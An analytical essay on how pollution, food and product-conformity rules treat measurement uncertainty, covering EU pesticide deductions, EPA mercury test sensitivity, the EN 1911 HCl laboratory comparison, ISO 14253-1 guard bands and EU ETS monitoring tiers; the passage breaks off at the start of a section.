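For pesticide residues in food, EU guidance on laboratory quality recommends that authorities deduct a default expanded uncertainty of 50% from the result before comparing it with the residue limit. The figure reflects how much results differ between European laboratories. A laboratory may use it only after showing that its own uncertainty is below 50%.

Since the deduction is half the result, food fails only when the measured residue is more than twice the limit. If the limit is 1 mg/kg, a result of 1.9 passes because 0.95 remains after the deduction, and a result of 2.2 fails because 1.1 remains.

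The default deduction is generous to food businesses, but it stops a poorly performing laboratory from enlarging the deduction. If authorities deducted each laboratory's own uncertainty, food would fail above 1.25 mg/kg at a laboratory with 20% uncertainty, above 1.8 mg/kg at one with 45%, and above 3.3 mg/kg if a laboratory could claim 70%. With the default, the cutoff is 2 mg/kg for every laboratory that qualifies.

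The next table compares the chance that contaminated food passes testing at two laboratories, one with an uncertainty of 20% and the other with 45%. The residue limit is again 1 mg/kg.

| True residue (mg/kg) | Own uncertainty deducted, U = 20% | Own uncertainty deducted, U = 45% | Default deducted, U = 20% | Default deducted, U = 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 0.1% | 52% | 87% | 69% |
| 2.5 | under 0.1% | 11% | 2% | 19% |

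The default works much like the flat deduction for chimneys. At 1.8 mg/kg, moving to the poorer laboratory would greatly improve the seller's chance of passing if authorities deducted each laboratory's own uncertainty, but it reduces that chance under the default. At 2.5 mg/kg, real measurement noise still helps the seller under both rules.

The drawback of this default is that food with 1.8 times the permitted residue usually passes, even when a very good laboratory tests it. A default of 25% would have the same effect on incentives and put the cutoff at 1.33 mg/kg, but fewer laboratories could meet it. The guidance makes one exception for safety, under which an authority may deduct less if the residue is also high enough to exceed the dose considered safe to eat in one day.

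A food business has little control over official tests, because the authority picks the laboratory. It has more control over the tests it commissions itself, for example before buying a shipment. A buyer who wants to avoid trouble with the authorities would choose a precise laboratory for these tests, while a seller who only needs a certificate might not.

### Who checks the laboratory?

All of these criteria depend on an uncertainty that the laboratory estimates itself. In accreditation, an independent body assesses a laboratory against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and examines how it validated its method and calculated its uncertainty. EU law generally requires accreditation for official food laboratories. For surface water, a European Commission directive requires quality management in line with ISO/IEC 17025 or an equivalent standard, but does not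 strictly require accreditation.

Surface water laboratories must also analyze reference materials and take part in proficiency tests at concentrations typical of their monitoring work. In a proficiency test, an organizer sends the same material to many laboratories and compares their results with a reference value. The most common score, the z-score, divides a laboratory's error by a tolerance that the organizer sets. This score reveals inaccurate results but does not account for the uncertainty that the laboratory declared.

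The zeta score takes that uncertainty into account:

zeta = (reported value − reference value) / √(u² of the laboratory + u² of the reference value)

A zeta score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction is not. Suppose a water sample contains 10 µg/l of arsenic, the reference value has a standard uncertainty of 0.2 µg/l, and a laboratory reports 12 µg/l. If the laboratory declared a standard uncertainty of 0.5 µg/l, its score is 3.7, and its error is much larger than that uncertainty can explain. If it declared 1 µg/l, the score is just under 2, and if it declared 2 µg/l, the score is about 1.

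The zeta score is therefore good at exposing laboratories that understate their uncertainty. That is useful here, because a laboratory whose real uncertainty is 80% can keep its surface water work by declaring 50%. The laboratory gains directly from such a claim, whoever benefits from the noisy results. If an auditor combines its zeta scores from ten proficiency tests, using a check that wrongly accuses an honest laboratory 5% of the time, the chance of catching it is about 70%. (This assumes random errors and very accurate reference values.)

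Overstatement is harder to detect, because a larger declared uncertainty always brings the zeta score closer to zero. A single test cannot expose it, but over ten tests an auditor can look for suspiciously small scores. Such a check would catch a laboratory that declares twice its real uncertainty about 90% of the time, but would catch one that overstates it by a quarter only about 20% of the time. Where the law deducts the declared uncertainty, as with chimneys in England and Wales, a modest exaggeration could go undetected through years of proficiency testing.

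Proficiency tests can also make a laboratory look better than it usually is. The staff normally know which sample is the test, so they may give it to their best analyst or measure it several times. An organizer can assess the laboratory's usual work more realistically by sending some samples under the name of an ordinary customer.

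## Does it help to prescribe the test method?

Performance criteria leave the choice of method to the laboratory or its customer. A regulator can go further and name the method. This stops a company from shopping for a method that finds too little, but it doesn't guarantee a precise result, because laboratories that follow the same standard can still disagree widely.

Operators can benefit from choosing the test method even when every option is sound. In England and Wales, regulators deduct at most 20% from a sulfur dioxide reading taken by wet chemistry and 15% from one taken with an instrument. If the limit is 50 mg/m³ and the reading is 60, a plant that gets the maximum deduction passes with wet chemistry, at 48, but fails with an instrument, at 51. An insensitive method can help even more because it may not detect the pollutant at all.

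### The mercury that old methods missed

In the United States, a plant that discharges wastewater into a river needs a permit, and it usually measures its own pollution at two stages. When it applies, the permitting authority uses its data to decide which pollutants need a limit. Once it has the permit, it tests regularly to show that it complies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approves the test methods, and dischargers often have several to choose from (EPA, 2016).

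The choice of test method made a large difference for mercury. *Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits* (Hanlon, 2007), a memo from the head of EPA's wastewater office, compared the approved methods. The last two columns of the table apply the memo's figures, in parts per trillion (ppt), to two discharges.

| Method | Approved | Lowest level it can measure (ppt) | Result at 60 ppt | Result at 3 ppt |
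|---|---|---|---|---|
| 245.1 and 245.2 | 1974 | 200 | Not detected | Not detected |
| 245.7 | 2007 | 5 | 60 | Not detected |
| 1631E | 2002 | 0.5 | 60 | 3 |

Most states' water quality criteria for mercury were between 1 and 50 ppt, and many states used 12 ppt to protect aquatic life. A plant that discharges 60 ppt under a permit limit of 12 ppt is at five times its limit. The violation would show up in a test using method 1631E, but the result under the older method 245.1 would be "not detected". The plant could discharge almost 17 times its limit before mercury was measurable with method 245.1.

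An insensitive test helps the regulated party even more at the application stage. If it reports mercury as "not detected", the authority may see no need to set a limit, and it will then have no mercury limit to breach for as long as the permit lasts.

Hanlon expected authorities to treat applications without sufficiently sensitive data as incomplete, but his memo was not binding and covered only mercury. Some states also doubted that they had the power to prescribe a method. EPA's 2014 final rule, *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)*, made the requirement binding, resolved the doubt about states' power, and extended the requirement to other chemical pollutants.

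A method now counts as "sufficiently sensitive" if its minimum level, EPA's term for the LOQ, is no higher than the permit limit or, for permit applications, the water quality criterion. If no approved method meets this requirement, the discharger must use the approved method with the lowest minimum level. This is stricter than the EU's fallback for surface water, which lets a country cite excessive costs.

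Applicants may also use a less sensitive method if their discharge contains enough of the pollutant for that method to quantify it. A discharger can't use this exception to hide a pollutant, because a result of "not detected" disqualifies the method. Hanlon had allowed the same exception for routine monitoring, but EPA left it out of the final rule.

Cost doesn't seem to be a good reason for using the older methods. EPA found that approved methods for the same pollutant generally cost about the same, although some commenters worried that too few laboratories could run the sensitive ones. EPA also acknowledged that a better method could force a plant to install more pollution controls even if its limit stayed the same. It had no data on how often this would happen, and it did not estimate the cost because it assumes in such analyses that plants already comply.

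An insensitive method could therefore save a discharger money, but that doesn't prove that dischargers chose one for this reason. EPA wrote that it had not expected applicants to mask a pollutant in this way, and it cited no cases of deliberate masking. A laboratory that had run method 245.1 since the 1970s could have kept using it out of habit and reported the same "not detected."

The rule still lets a discharger replace the published minimum level with a higher one for its own wastewater if other substances interfere with the test. EPA expects the laboratory to show that it first made a reasonable effort to clean up the sample, so a lot depends on how closely the authority checks this.

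Industry groups and treatment plants objected that EPA should consider precision, accuracy and selectivity (the ability to tell one substance from another) as well as sensitivity. EPA replied that it had already considered these when it approved the methods. Unless the permit names a method, a discharger can therefore still pick the least precise approved method that is sensitive enough.

### The European order of preference

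The EU gives operators less choice. Operators of large combustion plants and waste incinerators may use international (ISO), national or other standards only if CEN, the European standards body, has no standard. These alternatives must provide data "of an equivalent scientific quality". EU conclusions on best available techniques set the same order of preference for many other industries.

Brinkmann and colleagues explain why CEN standards take precedence over ISO and national methods. Before CEN adopts a method, laboratories from different countries test it in the laboratory and at industrial plants in different parts of Europe. CEN's members, which include the standards bodies of all EU countries, must then adopt the standard unchanged and withdraw any conflicting national standard. An ISO or national method may not reflect the experience or quality requirements of every member state.

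Despite the order of preference, a laboratory testing chimney gas may replace the reference method if it can demonstrate that another method is equivalent under the standard EN 14793. In outline, the laboratory describes the alternative method, determines its performance and works out its uncertainty. It then runs both methods side by side on the same gas and checks whether the alternative is repeatable enough and whether the two sets of results differ systematically. For water, Brinkmann and colleagues found no similar CEN standard as of 2017, though ISO and German documents describe statistical tests for the same purpose.

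A side-by-side comparison of an alternative method with the prescribed one needs enough data to detect bias. Suppose the alternative reads 1 mg/m³ low on average, and the differences between paired measurements have a standard deviation of 2 mg/m³. An ordinary significance test would detect the bias 29% of the time with ten pairs and 87% of the time with 40. A laboratory that wants approval for a method that reads low would therefore prefer a small, noisy trial, unless the rules also require it to show that any remaining bias is small.

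An equivalence test can reject an accurate method when the reference method is wrong. If the reference reads 10% low, a perfectly accurate alternative reads 11% higher than the reference and may fail. The laboratory would then have to show separately, for example with gas of a known concentration, that its method is more accurate.

### Same standard, different answers

The European reference method for HCl, EN 1911, is a good test of how much prescribing a method achieves. A team draws chimney gas through a heated probe and a filter, then bubbles it through water, which captures the HCl as chloride. A laboratory measures the chloride in the water. Coleman, Ellison and colleagues examined this last step at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute, in *Results from a blind comparison of chloride measurements by accredited laboratories* (2022).

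NPL first dissolved ordinary salt in pure water at five concentrations, equivalent to 1.9 to 9.8 mg/m³ of HCl in a chimney. It sent four samples of each concentration to each of six accredited laboratories, which made 120 measurements in all. The samples arrived with the usual paperwork for a real chimney test, so the laboratories didn't know anyone was testing them.

NPL then made more realistic samples by running 52 mixtures of HCl with sulfur dioxide, ammonia, nitrogen oxides and other gases through a simulated chimney. Its own staff collected the samples, and three of the six laboratories analyzed portions of each, for another 156 measurements. NPL didn't know the true chloride content of these samples precisely enough to use it as a reference, so it compared each result with the average of the three laboratories' results.

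With the salt solutions, 7 of the 120 results (5.8%) differed from the true value by more than the laboratory's stated uncertainty, which is close to the 5% expected at 95% confidence. With the simulated chimney samples in the same concentration range, 33 of 78 results (42.3%) differed from the average by more than the stated uncertainty.

The 42% figure understates the problem, because each laboratory's result is included in the average it is compared with, which brings the two closer together. If the three laboratories had stated their uncertainties correctly and made independent errors of similar size, only about 1.4% of the results should have differed from the average by more than the stated uncertainty. A rate of 42% suggests that the real scatter was about three times as large as they claimed.

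The results could still have met the standard. EN 1911 allows an uncertainty of 30% of the emission limit for the whole method, including the sampling. Coleman and colleagues set aside a typical 7.2% of the measured value for the sampling and checked whether the laboratories stayed within what was left. They also checked against a stricter allowance of 20%, which the English regulator recommends for calibrating a plant's own instruments. Calibration has to cover concentrations up to 1.5 times the limit, so the table does too.

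| Emission limit (mg/m³) | Concentrations covered (mg/m³) | Outside the 30% allowance | Outside the 20% allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–15 | 10 of 102 (9.8%) | 22 of 102 (21.6%) |
| 3 | 0–4.5 | 10 of 51 (19.6%) | 28 of 51 (54.9%) |

At a limit of 10, most of the excessive deviations occurred at concentrations above the limit, where a regulator would have to prove a breach. At a limit of 3, which is within the range the EU now considers achievable for incinerators, more than half of the results fell outside the stricter allowance.

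The laboratory analysis is probably not the largest source of error in EN 1911. In NPL's comparison of three laboratories, every result in the 0–10 mg/m³ range was within 3 mg/m³ of the average, whereas INERIS put the uncertainty of the whole method at about 10 mg/m³ when different teams used it at the present limit. Much of that uncertainty must come from sampling, or from errors that all three laboratories shared, which the comparison could not detect.

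Coleman and colleagues blame the standard more than the laboratories, because more than one laboratory had the problem. EN 1911 permits three analytical techniques. It sets several numerical requirements for sampling but only one for analysis: repeated measurements of the same sample must agree to within 2.5%. A laboratory whose results are consistently far too low can still meet this requirement.

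The sampling team may send its samples to any accredited laboratory. Coleman and colleagues worry that a plant's reported emissions could jump just because its contractor changed laboratories. An operator could also exploit differences between laboratories. If its true emissions are 12 mg/m³ and the limit is 10, a laboratory that reads 20% low would report 9.6, and the plant would pass even without a deduction for uncertainty. Prescribing the method doesn't remove this incentive as long as the operator or its contractor can choose who applies it.

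Coleman and colleagues propose that the next revision of EN 1911 list the main sources of error for each of the three techniques, ideally with a maximum for each source, and cap the uncertainty of the analysis as a whole. CEN has set such a cap for hydrogen fluoride, at 37% of the value. A cap that loose would not help much with HCl, where the whole method is supposed to achieve an uncertainty of 30% at the limit. If the analysis can't be improved, they suggest moving to portable optical instruments, which measure the gas directly.

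They also recommend that proficiency tests use realistic samples. Several countries test their laboratories by mailing them prepared solutions, but a laboratory that measures these accurately may still measure chimney emissions poorly.

### What a fixed method costs

Prescribed methods go out of date. CEN reviews its standards every five years, but the validation of EN 1911 was more than 20 years old when NPL did its study, and the mix of interfering gases may have changed since that validation. In the United States, the 1974 mercury methods were still approved in 2007, five years after EPA approved a method 400 times more sensitive.

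Approving a method for a new pollutant can take even longer. EPA (2025) proposed to approve tests for PFAS in wastewater, and in May 2026 EPA still listed the update as a proposal. Until a pollutant has an approved method, the sensitivity requirement doesn't apply to it. An applicant may use any suitable method and describe it, unless the authority requires a particular one. EPA originally planned to require sufficient sensitivity for these pollutants too, but dropped the idea after public comments.

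Regulators can reduce the delay. EPA lets laboratories make certain changes to an approved method without asking if the modified method still meets its performance requirements, and developers can apply for approval of new methods. EN 14793 offers a similar route in Europe. These routes help companies that want to measure better, but a company that benefits from an old method has no reason to use them.

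A prescribed method can also have a bias that goes undetected. Comparing laboratories reveals only the errors they don't share, so if they all lost HCl in the same type of probe, the comparison wouldn't show it. A second method based on a different principle could reveal the bias, but a strict mandate gives laboratories little reason to run one.

Some measurements have no independent true value. One of the proposed PFAS tests measures "adsorbable organic fluorine", which EPA (2024) calls a method-defined parameter. The prescribed procedure defines the quantity, and a different procedure would measure something else, so a free choice of method makes no sense. The result can still be a poor measure of how much harm the pollutants do.

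A shared bias is fairly harmless if the regulator set the limit using data from the same method. If the method reads 10% low, so did the data behind the limit, and the two errors roughly cancel. Improving the method can create a problem. EPA faced this with permits that require "no detect", because a more sensitive test can put a compliant plant in violation even if its discharge hasn't changed. If the technology behind the requirement can't reach the new method's minimum level, EPA lets the authority keep the old method. That is fair to the plant, but it makes the old method's insensitivity part of the limit.

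### One method, free choice or a referee?

A regulator can prescribe a single method, allow any method that meets performance criteria, or leave routine testing open and use a reference method to settle doubtful cases. To compare these designs, suppose a plant emits 12 mg/m³ against a limit of 10 and has three methods to choose from. The rule deducts the expanded uncertainty from the measured value.

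| Method | Bias | Standard uncertainty (mg/m³) | Plant's chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.5 | 2% |
| B | None | 1.5 | 73% |
| C | Reads 15% low | 0.5 | 94% |

If the operator is free to choose the method, it picks C. If the regulator prescribes A, the plant almost always fails, which is the best result available. But if the regulator prescribes C without knowing that it is biased, every plant in this position has a 94% chance of passing, and comparisons between laboratories won't reveal the mistake.

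Performance criteria work only for the properties they cover. A maximum expanded uncertainty of 2 mg/m³ excludes B but still allows C, because a method can be precise and still wrong. The regulator also needs to limit bias, and laboratories have to test for it on realistic samples. EPA's sensitivity requirement has the same weakness, since a method can detect tiny amounts and still measure them badly. An advantage of criteria is that laboratories can use a better method as soon as somebody shows that it meets them.

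With a referee, the operator can use C for routine tests, but the regulator may order a check with A. If it checks one in five of the tests that the plant passes, the plant's chance of getting through ten tests falls from 54% to 6%. The regulator has to order these checks itself, preferably at random, because an operator will never dispute a passing result.

The referee method also has to be at least as sensitive as the method it checks. EPA discusses a case where a discharger suspects that a gas chromatography result is a false positive and wants to check it with mass spectrometry, which identifies substances more reliably. The second method may be less sensitive, in which case its failure to find the pollutant doesn't show that the first result was wrong.

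Test results are easier to check for water than for air. A laboratory can often keep half of a water sample for a second analysis, but nobody can go back and sample gas that has already left the chimney. The reference team has to measure at the same time as the routine team, or come back later, when the plant may be running differently. A single mandatory method therefore makes more sense for periodic chimney tests than for wastewater, provided that the standard limits errors in analysis as well as in sampling and that someone other than the operator picks the laboratory.

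## What changes when uncertainty counts against whoever makes the claim?

Caps, performance criteria and prescribed methods limit how imprecise a measurement may be, but under the subtraction rule a violator still gains from the imprecision they allow. Companies that buy and sell machined parts have a default rule that removes most of this gain. Whoever claims that a part meets or fails its specification has to prove it despite the uncertainty.

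The rule comes from ISO 14253-1, *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2017). It covers the dimensions of machined parts and the errors of measuring equipment, and it applies unless the supplier and customer have agreed otherwise.

### Two guard bands and a gap

Suppose a shaft's diameter is allowed to differ from its target by up to 30 micrometers (µm), and the supplier measures it with a standard uncertainty of 5 µm. The guard band is 1.65 times that uncertainty, or 8.25 µm, so the supplier can prove conformity only if the shaft measures within 21.75 µm of the target. A customer who wants to return the shaft has to prove nonconformity, which requires a reading more than 38.25 µm off target with an equally good instrument.

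Neither side can prove its case when a reading is in the "uncertainty zone" between 21.75 and 38.25 µm, so the outcome depends on who is making the claim. A supplier checking its own shafts has to reject a shaft in this zone, while a customer checking a delivery has to accept it.

Higher measurement uncertainty also hurts the customer. If the customer's standard uncertainty is 10 µm instead of 5 µm, it can reject only shafts that measure more than 46.5 µm off target. A shaft that is actually 35 µm off is defective, but the customer would prove this 13% of the time with an uncertainty of 10 µm, compared with 26% with 5 µm.

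The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Geometrical Product Specifications (GPS)* (2023), a national edition with the same text, gives the principle behind both guard bands: the uncertainty "always counts against the party who is verifying". This holds even if that party hires an outside laboratory for the measurements.

Counting uncertainty against whoever makes the claim sometimes favors the regulated party. Traffic police and food inspectors make the accusation and control the measurement, so the uncertainty rightly counts against them. In chimney tests, the operator's laboratory takes the measurements to show that the plant complies, so by the same principle the uncertainty should count against the operator.

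### Three editions

The first edition of the ISO standard (1998) set the guard band at the full expanded uncertainty, with a coverage factor of 2. It already described the range of results in which neither side could prove its case. The second edition (2013) extended the standard from individual parts to populations of parts, with different rules for each.

Instead of setting the guard band at a fixed multiple of the uncertainty, the 2017 edition requires a 95% probability that the part conforms (or, for a customer's claim, that it doesn't). When the tolerance is wide compared with the uncertainty, only one end of the bell curve can cross a limit, so a guard band of 1.65u is enough. In most cases, this cuts the guard band to 82.5% of its old width. Shakarji and Phillips (2015) described the change in *Understanding the ramifications of important proposed changes to decision rules* while it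 was still a proposal.

The old guard band gave more protection than the 95% suggested, so suppliers rejected more good parts. The difference disappears when the tolerance is very narrow. If its full width is 3.92u, the true value could fall outside either limit, and the part passes only if it measures exactly in the middle. If the tolerance is any narrower, no reading can prove conformity. ISO has since reviewed the 2017 edition and confirmed it without changes.

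### The reversed formula

The chance of passing follows from the same reasoning as under the subtraction rule, with the guard band on the other side of the limit. For an upper limit L, a true value m and a standard uncertainty u, the supplier passes if its reading is at most L − 1.96u. (Using 1.96 keeps the results comparable with the earlier ones.) Therefore

chance of passing = Φ((L − m)/u − 1.96)

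Only the sign before 1.96 has changed. The table shows the results for a limit of 100 alongside the current guard band of 1.65u.

| Standard uncertainty (u) | True value 90, guard band 1.96u | True value 90, guard band 1.65u | True value 110, guard band 1.96u | True value 110, guard band 1.65u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 52% | 64% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
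| 10 | 17% | 26% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 7% | 13% | 0.7% | 1.6% |

With the wider guard band, every supplier's chance of passing approaches 2.5% as u grows. Noise can still raise a violator's chance by up to 2.5 percentage points, but it can lower a compliant supplier's by almost 97.5. Under the subtraction rule, these two figures are swapped.

The financial incentive also reverses. If a failed test costs €200,000, halving u from 10 to 5 is worth about €70,000 per test to the supplier at 90. Under the subtraction rule, a violator at 110 gained the same amount by doubling u from 5 to 10.

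A supplier can also change its product to stay further below the limit. To pass 97.5% of the time with the wider guard band, it has to aim for a true value of about 61 when u is 10, 80 when u is 5, and 92 when u is 2. If staying further below the limit is expensive, a better instrument may pay for itself. Averaging more readings also helps, as long as the errors are random. When each reading has a u of 20, averaging 16 of them raises the chance of passing at a true value of 90 from 7% to 52%, and averaging 64 raises it to 98%.

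Phillips, Estler and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Calculation of Measurement Uncertainty Using Prior Information* (1998) that the ISO rules "reward accurate metrology" by widening the range of readings that prove conformity. They described this incentive but did not study whether it led companies to buy better instruments.

### The temptation to understate

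Since a small uncertainty now helps the supplier, the supplier can gain by understating it. If it declares an expanded uncertainty U, its chance of passing is Φ((L − U − m)/u), where u is still the true standard uncertainty. A supplier at 90 with a true u of 10 should declare U = 19.6, and would then pass 17% of the time. If it declares 3.9, as though u were 2, it passes 73% of the time. The same false figure would raise the chance of passing for a violator at 110 from 0.2% to 8%.

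Laboratories already have a commercial reason to report small uncertainties. Phillips and Krystek note that readers of calibration reports often take the size of the uncertainty as a sign of the laboratory's quality, and *Decision Rules and Risk Analysis* (2014) adds that smaller values are generally worth more. Under the subtraction rule, a laboratory's wish to look competent partly offsets its customer's wish for a large deduction, but when uncertainty counts against whoever makes the claim, both the laboratory and its customer want a small figure.

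Understating uncertainty is still less dangerous than overstating it. Nobody can declare an uncertainty below zero, and a supplier who declares exactly zero is judged by simple acceptance, where the violator at 110 passes 16% of the time if the actual u is 10. Overstatement has no such limit under an uncapped subtraction rule, so a large enough figure lets anyone pass. Proficiency tests also expose understatement more easily than overstatement, though a machine shop that measures its own parts may never take one.

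However, suppliers that overstate their uncertainty out of honest caution lose money by rejecting more good parts. Phillips, Estler and colleagues modeled a process in which about 99% of parts measure within tolerance, and found that the cost of the ISO rule was particularly sensitive to overestimating the uncertainty. Their assumptions fit the shaft example if readings from the production line have a standard deviation of 10 µm. With the current guard band, a supplier that correctly states its u of 5 µm rejects 2.9% of its good shafts. If it overestimates u by half, it rejects 7.7%. If it states only half the real value, it rejects 0.9%, but the number of defective shafts it passes rises from about 13 to 64 per million. The customer would have trouble noticing such a small increase, although a single defective part can matter a great deal in an aircraft.

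### Who pays for the protection?

Nearly all the shafts rejected under this rule are good. The next table compares three rules for the same production line, again with u = 5 µm.

| Rule | Largest accepted deviation (µm) | Good shafts rejected | Defective shafts accepted (per million made) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 guard band, 2u | 20 | 4.5% | 6 |
| 2017 guard band, 1.65u | 21.75 | 2.9% | 13 |
| Simple acceptance | 30 | 0.2% | 180 |

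Whether this is worthwhile depends on what a defective shaft costs. Phillips and colleagues assumed that accepting a bad part costs 15 times as much as rejecting a good one. At that ratio, simple acceptance is much cheaper than either guard band. The 2017 guard band becomes the cheaper choice only when the ratio exceeds about 150. That exact threshold is unreliable because it depends on the extreme tails of the bell curve, which Phillips and colleagues warn real production may not follow.

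Phillips and colleagues suggest using the supplier's own records to make the rule cheaper. If past production was stable and centered on the target, a reading far from the target is more likely to include a measurement error in that direction. Combining the reading with the record moves the estimate toward the historical average and reduces its uncertainty. In the shaft example, the supplier could then accept readings up to about 28.5 µm off target, instead of 20 µm under the 1998 rule. They calculate that this would cut the cost of wrong decisions by 87%.

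ISO's current edition deliberately leaves out such prior knowledge, which makes the rule simpler to apply and leaves the supplier with one less input to control. A record from the summer may not describe parts made in the winter, for example, and a supplier with a drifting process would benefit from citing its better years. A customer that agrees to the use of past records would want to see them and check that they are still representative.

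Small firms probably bear a disproportionate share of the cost. Suppose a €50,000 instrument halves u from 5 to 2.5 µm, which reduces total rejections from about 3% to 0.4%. If each rejected shaft costs €20, the instrument saves about 51 cents per shaft made and pays for itself after roughly 98,000 shafts. A factory that makes a million shafts a year would recover the price in five weeks, while a workshop that makes 10,000 would need almost ten years. The workshop could send its parts to an outside laboratory, but it would pay for every measurement.

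If operators had to add measurement uncertainty to each reading, they could not prove compliance for some pollutants. INERIS found an uncertainty of about 10 mg/m³ for hydrogen chloride at the present incinerator limit of 10 mg/m³, so a single reading could never prove compliance, however clean the gas was. For carbon monoxide, with an uncertainty of 6 mg/m³ and a limit of 50 mg/m³, a reading of 44 mg/m³ or less would be enough.

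A regulator could soften the change by raising the nominal limit. With a limit of 120 and a competent laboratory's U of 20, the plant would pass with a reading of up to 100, as it does under simple acceptance with a limit of 100. Plants would still benefit from better measurement, because a U of 10 would raise the cutoff to 110. But plants with precise instruments could then emit more, as they can under the EU's flat deduction.

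### The reseller in the middle

A dealer who buys and resells shafts is first a customer and then a supplier of the same part. If a shaft measures 28 µm off target and the dealer's u is 5 µm, the shaft is probably good, but the dealer has to keep it. Returning it takes a reading above 38.25 µm, and proving to the dealer's own customer that it conforms takes a reading of 21.75 µm or less.

The Bureau of Indian Standards edition suggests that the dealer use the manufacturer's result instead of its own. A manufacturer with a u of 2 µm can prove conformity for readings up to 26.7 µm. If the manufacturer measured this shaft at 25 µm, the dealer can use that certificate to prove conformity to its own customer.

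The arrangement avoids a duplicate inspection, but it also discourages the dealer from measuring. The dealer's reading can't improve on a valid certificate, and it may reveal a problem that the dealer can't pass back to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer understated its uncertainty, the mistake passes down the whole supply chain. The final customer can still check the shaft, but it has to prove nonconformity, and the uncertainty of its own measurement counts against it.

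### Arguing about the uncertainty itself

Stated uncertainty matters enough that ISO wrote a separate procedure, ISO 14253-3, for disputes about it. According to ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2011), the most common dispute is a customer questioning a supplier's figure. The party that made the measurement has to justify the total uncertainty and every component of its uncertainty budget, the list of error sources behind that total. ISO acknowledges that two people can honestly arrive at different figures because their knowledge and assumptions differ.

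The two sides can stop at any point where they agree. They may simply adopt one side's figure or negotiate a new one without further documentation. Otherwise the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. If the measuring party has only stated a number, it prepares an uncertainty budget.
2. It shows the budget and the supporting documents to the other side.
3. The two sides establish whether they disagree about particular components, such as the allowance for temperature, or about the budget as a whole.
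4. They work through the disputed parts in order, and the measuring party carries every major change through to the final U.
5. If they still disagree, a third party evaluates the budget.

The supplier and customer can also call in a third party at the start. ISO prefers them to settle the uncertainty before signing the contract, when neither knows which parts will be near the limit and a dispute costs less.

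This is a much closer examination than a laboratory's figure normally gets in chimney testing, where the English regulator investigates only if the figure exceeds the maximum. It works because the customer has money at stake and often has the expertise to read an uncertainty budget. A plant's neighbors have no contract and cannot see the budget, so the regulator would have to ask the questions for them. Letting the operator and regulator negotiate a figure without documentation would also be a mistake, because a wrong figure would harm other people, whereas a supplier and customer who agree on one mostly harm themselves.

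### Agreeing on another rule

The supplier and customer can replace the whole default rule or only its 95% probability if they record the change in writing. ISO's *Geometrical product specifications (GPS)* (2012), a technical report on alternative rules, recommends involving designers, measurement specialists and managers in the choice. The designer knows what happens if a shaft is slightly too thick, the measurement specialist knows how well the company can measure it, and the managers know what mistakes would cost.

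Phillips and Krystek describe the aim as balancing the cost of accepting bad products against the cost of rejecting good ones, a balance that depends on the product. Simple acceptance with a limit on uncertainty may be enough for a decorative bracket, but the default guard band might be too narrow for a part that could bring down an aircraft. The parties can also agree on a third outcome besides pass and fail. In one of UKAS's examples, a pressure of up to 120 kilopascals passes, one above 130 fails, and anything in between leads to a retest. Under this rule, no verdict is valid unless the expanded uncertainty is 2 kilopascals or less.

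Agreeing on a guard band doesn't prevent every dispute. *Guidelines for Decision Rules* (2002), from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), notes that a supplier and a customer with different instruments can reach opposite verdicts on the same part, and advises them to agree in advance how to resolve this. It also requires a decision rule to cover repeated measurements and discarded data. This matters even under the strict default, because a part exactly at its limit has a 5% chance of passing one measurement with the current guard band, but a 40% chance if the supplier may measure it ten times and keep the best result.

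Economic balancing works well in a contract because the price can compensate whoever takes on more risk. A customer that agrees to simple acceptance, for example, can ask for a discount. A plant's neighbors get no such compensation for breathing more dust, so the operator's savings are a poor basis for choosing the rule. A legislature has to weigh the harm, and it may reasonably decide that the uncertainty should count against the operator in routine reporting but against the state in a prosecution. The operator would then have to use a guard band to show that it complies, and a result in the uncertainty zone would lead to more testing instead of a fine. The operator would no longer gain from a vague result, and the regulator would still need solid proof before punishing anyone.

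## How does greenhouse gas accounting make uncertainty costly?

Greenhouse gas rules handle measurement uncertainty in two main ways, and neither lets a company deduct the uncertainty from its emissions. In the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), power stations and factories pay for the best estimate of what they emitted, and the rules limit how uncertain that estimate may be. Carbon credit programs issue one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2) that a project has kept out of the air or removed from it. Many of them issue fewer credits when the estimate is uncertain, so the uncertainty counts against the seller, as it does for a supplier of machined parts.

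### Paying for the best estimate

An ETS operator must surrender one emission allowance for every tonne of CO2 it emits. The European Commission's guidance document *The Monitoring and Reporting Regulation* (2021) points out that an operator can't surrender "N ± x%" allowances, only N. If measurement errors are random, overestimates and underestimates cancel over the years, so a noisier measurement doesn't change the operator's average bill.

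The operator therefore gains nothing from measuring either well or badly, and good instruments cost money. Reducing uncertainty is against its financial interest, although according to the guidance it is in everybody's interest, so the European Commission has to require accuracy directly. It sets tiers, each with a maximum uncertainty at 95% confidence for the amount of fuel burned in a calendar year.

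The guidance gives the example of a plant that burns 280,000 tonnes of coal a year. If each tonne contains 0.025 terajoules of energy and each terajoule releases 95 tonnes of CO2, the plant emits 665,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. At €80 per allowance, those emissions cost it €53 million. The table shows how much uncertainty each tier would allow this plant.

| Tier | Maximum uncertainty | Coal (tonnes) | CO2 (tonnes) | Value at €80 |
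|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% | 21,000 | 49,900 | €4.0 million |
| 2 | 5% | 14,000 | 33,300 | €2.7 million |
| 3 | 2.5% | 7,000 | 16,600 | €1.3 million |
| 4 | 1.5% | 4,200 | 10,000 | €0.8 million |

If the ETS used the subtraction rule, the last column would show the plant's yearly saving, and moving from tier 4 to tier 1 would be worth more than €3 million.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets the required tier by installation size. Category C installations emit more than 500,000 tonnes a year, and category B installations emit between 50,000 and 500,000. Both must meet the highest tier, which is tier 4 for fuel quantities. Category A installations are smaller and have lower minimums, such as tier 2 for gas and tier 1 for coal. For a fuel that contributes very little to the total, any operator may use a conservative estimate instead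 of meeting a tier.

### One power station

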